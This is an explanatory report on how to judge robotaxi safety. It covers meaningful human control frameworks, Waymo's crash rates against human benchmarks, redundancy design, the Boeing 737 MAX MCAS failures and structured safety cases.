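An engineer can't do much with an instruction to "track the relevant reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes four properties that designers can work towards. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, developed the properties by working out what might satisfy the two conditions. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and a program that screens job applicants, but did not build either. The last column of the table applies each property to the cyclist.

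| Property | What it requires | For the robotaxi behind the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | Designers define where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can, and keep it within those limits | The company lists the streets and conditions in which the car may overtake cyclists |
| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | The software predicts how cyclists move, and the staff know when those predictions are poor |
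| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Nobody is responsible for more than she has the authority to change, or has authority she is unable to use | The manager who answers for the overtaking rule can suspend it |
| Links between the machine's actions and people's decisions | People know they are responsible when they decide, and investigators can later find the decision | A log shows who approved crossing solid lines, and on what evidence |

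The property about ability and authority rules out a common arrangement. A driver may have the final say over an automated car on paper, but if the car alerts her to a danger too late for her to act, she shouldn't carry the responsibility. The property about links goes further than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The original condition requires that a suitable person exist, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want a record that lets others find that person. For a company with thousands of cars and hundreds of engineers, the record may be the more useful requirement.

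*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes nine principles meant to suit any autonomous machine. Calvert developed them by comparing work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and by consulting six experts about related ideas. Several restate the theory, including tracking and tracing. Calvert adds redundancy, meaning backups in case part of the system fails. Another principle concerns correction over time. A user or a learning machine may improve through experience, and people further from the machine, such as designers and regulators, can change the software or the rules after evaluating how it performs. For example, if cyclists complained that robotaxis followed them too closely, the company could increase the following distance in every car.

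Calvert's framework is a diagram of who can influence the machine. The machine and its user are in the middle, with a remote supervisor at the edge of this central group and designers, trainers, regulators and the wider society further out. The diagram could help a city find out whom to contact when a fleet causes problems. Calvert works through a medical example on paper but does not test the framework on a working system, and concedes that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing.

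Suryana's dissertation comes closest to building people's reasons into the car's control system. An ordinary motion controller predicts the car's path a short way ahead and chooses the steering and speed. The dissertation adds a supervisory layer that checks whether the car's behaviour fits a mathematical model of people's reasons, and triggers an adjustment if it doesn't. A related method scores possible paths past a cyclist by how well each serves the reasons of the people involved. Developers could add such a layer without designing a new controller, though they would still have to validate its safety. The main attraction is that the weight given to the cyclist's safety relative to the passenger's time becomes an explicit number, which outsiders can inspect and dispute.

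### Whose reasons, and how would anyone know?

The theory is ambiguous because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is something that counts in favour of acting. A passenger who is late for a flight may want the car to frighten the cyclist out of the way, but nobody should build a car that responds to that motivating reason. So tracking should concern normative reasons, as the phrase "moral reasons" suggests. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, whereas it should fail the condition if tracking concerns normative reasons.

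The normative reading has another problem. Tracking can help settle who is responsible only if different people have different reasons, as the passenger and the cyclist seem to. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think that everyone ultimately has the same reasons, such as to minimize harm, so they could not accept the theory as it stands.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial reply. They grant that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral choice, and that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. It might be simplest to say that the people who control a machine are those whose aims it actually serves, and to treat whether it ought to serve them as a separate question. On this view, the commander is in control of her weapon, which is why she is guilty, and the impatient passenger has no claim to control the car. But proving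 that a robotaxi is under human control would not show that it treats cyclists decently.

The theory also doesn't settle conflicts between good reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules give little help when the law conflicts with the value of a cyclist's life, because both reasons are towards the distant end of their ordering. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) reply in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that society should decide which people and reasons are relevant, and that nobody should standardise the decision once and for all. That is fair, but somebody has to decide before the car encounters a cyclist. Suryana's ordering is a sensible starting point, although experts on automated vehicles have no special authority over how much risk a cyclist should bear.

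Measuring control is harder still. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a scorecard for tracing that rates four things from 0 to 5: whether anyone or anything exerts operational control, how far people are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their own responsibility for it. The assessor gives each item the highest score that any person achieves, but caps it at the score on any earlier item. A car that a person and software take turns driving scored 5 and 4 on the first two items but only 2 on each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2.

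The ratings are subjective, but a worse flaw seems to be that the method takes the best score for each item separately. An engineer who understands the software perfectly and a manager who fully accepts responsibility could together earn top marks, even if neither has the other's understanding. Tracing requires one person to do both, so the scorecard could miss the gap it is meant to find.

Tracking raises different difficulties because it depends on what a car would do in situations that may never arise. In an earlier model from the same Delft project, a highly automated car gradually learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The researchers could express those two aims mathematically, but they had no workable formula for how society's values affect how much risk is acceptable. Suryana instead gathered evidence from driving-simulator experiments and Tesla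 drivers' accounts of their partially automated cars. Data on how the driver and vehicle behaved could capture some aspects of tracking in particular encounters, but they could not establish tracing, because a car's movements don't show whether anyone understands the car or feels responsible for it.

Defenders of the theory answer that control comes in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard their four properties as necessary but not sufficient and set no threshold for any of them, but they think improving any one still gives people more meaningful control. One proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Calvert goes further and presents the idea's breadth, which critics call vagueness, as its main strength, because it covers everyone from the user to the legislature. Breadth helps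 in listing the people with influence, but a regulator deciding whether to grant a permit needs to know what would count as failing.

Some failures are easy enough to recognise without a score. Engineers can put a simulated cyclist in front of the car, then make her wobble or add an oncoming lorry, and see whether the car responds. An investigator can ask the company who approved crossing solid lines and what that person knew about the software at the time. If the company can't name anyone, its cars fail the tracing condition.

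## What do crash records show about reliability?

A robotaxi that responds correctly to a simulated cyclist may still occasionally hit a real one, and the most direct way to learn how often is to count collisions. Crash records omit failures that don't end in a collision, such as a car blocking a junction for an hour while everyone steers around it. But collisions are the failures people fear most, and one company's robotaxis have now driven far enough for the counts to be informative.

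### Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers

Crash counts mean little without mileage, because a fleet that doubles its mileage should have about twice as many crashes even if its driving is just as safe. Researchers therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare that rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. In the United States, data on robotaxi crashes come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Data on human drivers' crashes usually come from police records.

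To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo uses human crash rates from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless service that expanded from part of San Francisco to the whole county. In its early testing areas, the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove mostly in busier places, where the human rate was over 30% above the average.

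Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to count the same thing. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as crash-prone as they are, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

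NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police, whereas robotaxi companies must report every alleged injury. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly better than they are.

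The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |
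| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |

The first row includes crashes in which somebody only mentions a sore neck at the scene, while the last includes only those in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Serious crashes matter more and are harder to leave unreported, but they are much rarer, so chance affects their count more.

The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had about 169.

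The methods come from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A year later they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The injury result has barely changed since the first study, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

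Insurance claims provide a partly independent check, since an injured person can file a claim regardless of what the company tells the regulator. In a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles, Di Lillo and colleagues found 76% fewer property-damage claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. Their later analysis of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re led this work, but Waymo employees were among its authors.

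### Why rare harms need so many miles

A fleet with a clean record may be safe or may have been lucky. If its true rate of some harm is *r* per mile and the harms happen independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per mile. A record of 100 million miles without a death therefore shows only that the rate is probably below three deaths per 100 million miles.

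American drivers do better than that. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The report concluded that nobody could prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release.

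A fleet with no deaths needs the fewest miles to support the same claim. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates in the billions rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes limits suited to zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't rely on the bell curve, but it is a good reason to use exact methods on records as short as Waymo's.

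Waymo has since driven distances that looked impossible in 2016, mostly by running a taxi service rather than a test programme. Its cars covered about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, and the 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years. A crash record becomes informative much sooner for more common harms. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so a fleet could show that it did better by driving about 800,000 miles without one.

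### Fifty expected, three observed

Serious injuries lie between these extremes. Waymo's data through March 2026 showed 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220.6 million miles, or 47 fewer. If 47 is 94% of the number expected from human drivers, that number is 50 (47 ÷ 0.94), and Waymo's cars had 3.

Three crashes is a small number, and the same cars on the same roads might easily have had one or six. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a range for the cars' true average over this distance. If that average were 8.8 crashes, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, they would have three or more equally rarely. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is between 82% and 99% fewer than 50.

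This interval accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. It ignores possible error in the expected 50, which depends on police records, mileage estimates and the weighting of districts. But 50 would have to be almost six times too high for the true expected number to be 8.8. Phoenix has the lowest human rate of the five areas, at 0.12 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If human drivers were that safe everywhere Waymo operates, they would still have had about 26 such crashes over the same mileage.

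The three could also be an undercount, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report by the time it publishes. More crashes have happened since. Waymo's June data still imply three, now against 58 expected, but The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian and then hit a Waymo. The Machine Record also lists two later collisions that, like the July one, someone else started. A wrong-way SUV struck a Waymo in Los Angeles in September, and a speeding car struck one in Atlanta in October.

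If police reports confirm those three injuries as serious, Waymo's count will have doubled in four months. Human drivers would probably have had about 14 more serious crashes over the same distance, so the reduction would still be about 92%. A few more crashes could change the exact percentage, but not the conclusion that serious crashes are much rarer.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a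 car.

That left 736 crashes, most of them trivial. Teoh and colleagues read each account instead of guessing how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. If no two of the three reviewers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver in it.

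Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by then, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes involving injury was 81% lower.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the accounts often lacked detail. But police were involved in only 68% of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable, which suggests they were, if anything, too strict with Waymo. The study isn't wholly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such comparisons. However, Teoh and Kidd chose which crashes to count and used their own, simpler human benchmark.

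### What can be said about deaths?

At least two fatal crashes have involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo and a car behind it were waiting at a red light in San Francisco. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV hit them from behind at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, called it the country's first fatal collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat.

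The other crash, in September 2025, began when a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a car park. A passing car then struck the motorcyclist in the road and drove off, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist died in hospital.

Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo drove, compared with two Waymo vehicles. The national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 is not comparable, because it counts people killed, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes.

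Two against an estimated six is encouraging but could be luck. A fleet with a true average of six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The estimate is also rough because it covers whole urban areas, including fast roads where Waymo drives less. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference in deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them.

In both crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Excluding them would reduce Waymo's count to zero, but that would be fair only if the many blameless human drivers among the 4,895 were excluded too.

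### Can a company choose its own benchmark?

Most of these figures come from Waymo, which has billions of dollars at stake, and its choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27 for the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9. Waymo's benchmark gives heavy weight to crowded central streets, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

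Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the benchmark it chose but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares driving on city streets with driving across a whole region, and counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers. Since Waymo's rate is lower even in that comparison, there is good reason to believe that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, though less reason to believe that the reduction is exactly 90%.

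Waymo's researchers reply that they reduce the risk of bias by publishing benchmarks before they have results to compare against them. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage and crash list, so a critic who dislikes the weighting can calculate the result without it.

Another complaint is that the average driver is a low standard, since the human figures include people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may reasonably want the first comparison, while a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs something closer to the second. Waymo says no public data show how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way. The nearest substitute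 is Di Lillo and colleagues' comparison with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's advantage over those drivers was only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well they drive. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured somebody, using reports from every US operator between 2021 and 2024. The share was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers. It was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the 38-point gap.

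Waymo argues persuasively that empty seats don't explain the whole reduction in injuries. It says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its cars have 82% fewer airbag crashes, the same reduction as for injuries. Having fewer people at risk also benefits the city, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. But empty trips don't protect passengers, so the injury figure probably overstates how much safer they are.

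### Software that keeps changing

MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A human driver also changes, but slowly and not at the same time as thousands of others.

Waymo replies that it pools data from all its versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. The second point is correct, since more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles were driven after the IIHS study period ended in December 2024.

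Subtracting the March data from the June data isolates recent driving, which had about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 per million for all earlier driving. Late reports could raise the newer figure, and the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that newer versions drive worse.

Reimer's objection is stronger for the next version. Past miles can't show that an update due next week is safe, though they do help the company notice quickly if it isn't. Waymo's cars drive about 560,000 miles a day, so an update that made them as bad as average human drivers would lead to about 15 injury crashes in a week instead of two or three. The company would notice, but only after a dozen extra crashes. An update that made only fatal crashes more likely could go unnoticed for much longer.

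### New cities and new roads

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts operating later, and their figures for Austin show why. Waymo had two reportable crashes there in 555,000 miles, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high, so the data couldn't show whether Waymo was safer or less safe than human drivers in Austin. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and has 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

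Across the five areas, Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, although the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. This suggests that the cars' performance carries over fairly well from one large, warm American city to another. It is much weaker evidence about winter driving in a city like Boston, since none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

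The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate analysis. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore doesn't show how its cars behave at 65 miles an hour, a concern for some regulators.

### Errors that the figures miss

On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car wasn't cleared for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but then an SUV pulled out to pass and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

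Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found this case in the federal reports. Nothing touched the Waymo. Police records don't count vehicles that weren't touched, so Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison to treat both sides alike. This rule is defensible for comparing rates, but it means a crash the robotaxi probably helped cause doesn't count against it. The construction-zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban don't appear either, because they involved no collision.

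Understanding AI reviewed reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody in circumstances where it might plausibly share the blame. In that crash, the Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Most of the other possible mistakes involved excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place or staying there too long. A Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes.

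Waymo wrote the accounts behind this reading, and they may favour its cars. Jang had a language model classify crash accounts written by operators across the industry. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these from the written accounts.

Needless braking by robotaxis doesn't seem to explain why so many of their crashes are rear-end crashes. Understanding AI found a couple of cases where it may have caused one, but if this were common, drivers would run into the back of Waymos more often than into other cars. Teoh and colleagues estimated that they do so 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes, the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

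### What the other operators disclose

Researchers can't calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's American competitors, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo had 64 reportable driverless crashes and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41. Without Cruise's mileage, those counts don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

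Because mileage is missing, Jang's study compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate. It finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes involving human drivers. But this method can't show how often an operator crashes, and it depends on companies filling in the forms the same way. Where the form asks for the type of driver, Waymo writes "none", while Cruise wrote "remote". A researcher who kept only the "none" reports from 2021 to 2024 would have 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

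Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and the shuttle company May Mobility reported two, according to Understanding AI. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Both companies describe what happened in their crashes, but Tesla redacts the description from its reports, along with almost everything else of importance.

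China publishes no crash data. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That is enough to estimate its injury rate well, but outsiders can't count the injuries. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. In April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

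Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. The months without injury crashes are weak evidence of safety unless we know how many miles the robotaxis drove. If they drove 10 million miles in those months, then by the 3/*n* rule their injury crash rate was probably below 0.3 per million miles, less than a tenth of Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. If they drove half a million, the rate could have been as high as 6, nearly double that benchmark. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles separate, so that outsiders could tell these cases apart.

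## How can safety be designed in and argued for before the record exists?

Even a company that publishes data on every mile its cars drive has no service record before launch. Someone must still decide whether the cars may carry passengers, based only on how engineers built them, how they performed in tests, and whether the company's reasons for calling them safe are sound. The same problem recurs on a smaller scale with every new city and every major software update.

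### Designing for failure

The simplest way to avoid failures is to leave out the hardest parts of the job. A company that doubts its cars can handle snow can operate them only in places like Phoenix, where snow is rare. But something has to enforce that limit. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety engineers have often left enforcement to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce the limit itself by refusing any trip that would take it outside its operating domain. It also needs a safe response when conditions change too fast for it to leave, as when fog rolls in over a bridge.

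Parts also fail inside the domain. If the brakes fail in an ordinary car, the driver can pull the handbrake, but a driverless car needs a second way to brake that software can operate. It needs overlapping sensors for the same reason. A backup's value depends on whether it fails independently of the original.

Suppose each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that one failure in every hundred comes from something the units share, such as a power supply, and disables both. The chance of losing both to a shared cause in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million, which makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely than if all failures were independent.

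The table applies this to a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Arrangement | A car has no working unit | Somewhere in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, no backup | Once in 10,000 hours | Four times a day |
| Two independent units; the car stops within an hour of the first failure | Once in 100 million hours | Once in seven years |
| The same, but 1% of failures disable both | Once in about 1 million hours | Every 25 days |
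| The same, but 10% of failures disable both | Once in about 100,000 hours | Every two or three days |
| Two independent units; mechanics find failures only at an inspection every 1,000 hours | Once in about 100,000 hours | Every two or three days |

These rates are illustrative, but they show why engineers worry about common-cause failures, which disable the backup along with the original. One splash of mud can block two cameras behind the same windscreen, and two computers running the same program share its bugs. The usual remedies are separate wiring and power, and sensors that work in different ways. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, doesn't need daylight as a camera does, though heavy rain can degrade both.

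A backup also loses most of its value if nobody notices the first failure. In the last row, each unit has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing between inspections, so both fail in about 1 in 100 of those 1,000-hour periods. The car therefore has to detect its own faults, for instance by testing the backup brakes before each trip or comparing sensors that ought to agree. If the car has only two sensors to compare and they disagree, the software can't tell which one is wrong. A third sensor lets it go with the majority.

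### When stopping isn't safe

A car that finds a fault it can't work around has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. Koopman and Widen collected incidents in which this went badly. In one, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over. Getting out of the traffic lane is normally safer, but here the car dragged the pedestrian underneath it. The Waymo that strayed onto Route 101 in October 2025 had the opposite problem of staying in a live lane.

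Stopping can also harm people who are nowhere near the car. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody definitively showed that the delays had injured anyone, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine increases the risk to the people waiting for help.

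Whole groups of robotaxis have stopped at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Another group was stranded after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. These were common-cause failures, in which one event stops many cars. An earthquake that disconnected every car in the city could cause a much larger one, just when ambulances need the roads. Designers could reduce the danger by letting a disconnected car drive on to somewhere it won't block traffic, if it can still drive safely without help.

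### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a company can get several of these measures wrong together. Pilots fly the airliner, but it also had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat higher and further forward. This made the control column feel lighter in some manoeuvres than regulations allow, and Boeing added MCAS to correct this, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020).

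On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabiliser when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a safer version that Boeing had already designed for a military tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS on the MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Three months later Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the single sensor.

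Boeing thought one sensor was enough because it assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and respond within four seconds. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and at that level its analysis didn't require a second sensor.

After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined this assumption and found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. A real failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings while the pilots were trying to work out what was wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, rather than the assumed four, and found the result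 "catastrophic".

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft's previous crew had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft, but Boeing's design depended on every crew doing so. In March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other, and 157 people died.

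The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and won't use them for MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by far more than that on both accident flights. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots must be able to counter it with the column alone. Another monitor blocks erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

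Comparing two sensors would not help if both were wrong in the same way. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a calibration error from an earlier repair, and a workshop could make the same error on both sensors. The manufacturer's repair manual now includes an independent final check for such errors. If that check fails, the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser still provides a defence.

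Robotaxi designers can copy only part of the MCAS solution. A 737 flies well with MCAS switched off, but a car that can't rely on its view of the road still needs some view of it to reach a safe stop. Designers can copy the rule about reaction times, which Uber's reliance on a safety driver in Tempe would also have violated.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Boeing erred partly in its reasoning, because its conclusion about the sensor relied on a poorly tested assumption about pilots. A safety case is meant to expose such assumptions. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. California now requires companies to describe a safety case when they apply for a permit, according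 to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

A safety case begins with a claim and defines its terms. In Hawkins's example, the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", so the case must state which pump it covers, what counts as routine and how safe is adequate. The argument then divides the claim into smaller ones, such as one for each hazard, until a test or analysis can support each one directly.

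After each division, Hawkins wants the author to look for reasons the argument may be wrong, which safety engineers call "defeaters". Some would show that the claim is false, as when a company's own records contain a failure it says is impossible. Others would show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars detect pedestrians in time to avoid hitting them on streets with a 25 mph speed limit, when there is no fog or snow. Part of its case might look like this, with invented figures.

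| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within 21 metres on a wet road | Braking tests at 25 miles an hour | The test cars had new tyres |
| It detects pedestrians at least 30 metres away | 3,000 approaches to dummies on a closed course, with no misses | Every dummy was an upright adult |
| It still does so after losing any one sensor | Engineers disconnect each sensor in turn and repeat the tests | Mud may cover several sensors at once |
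| It slows down where parked vans could hide a pedestrian | Simulations of children stepping out | Real children may run faster |

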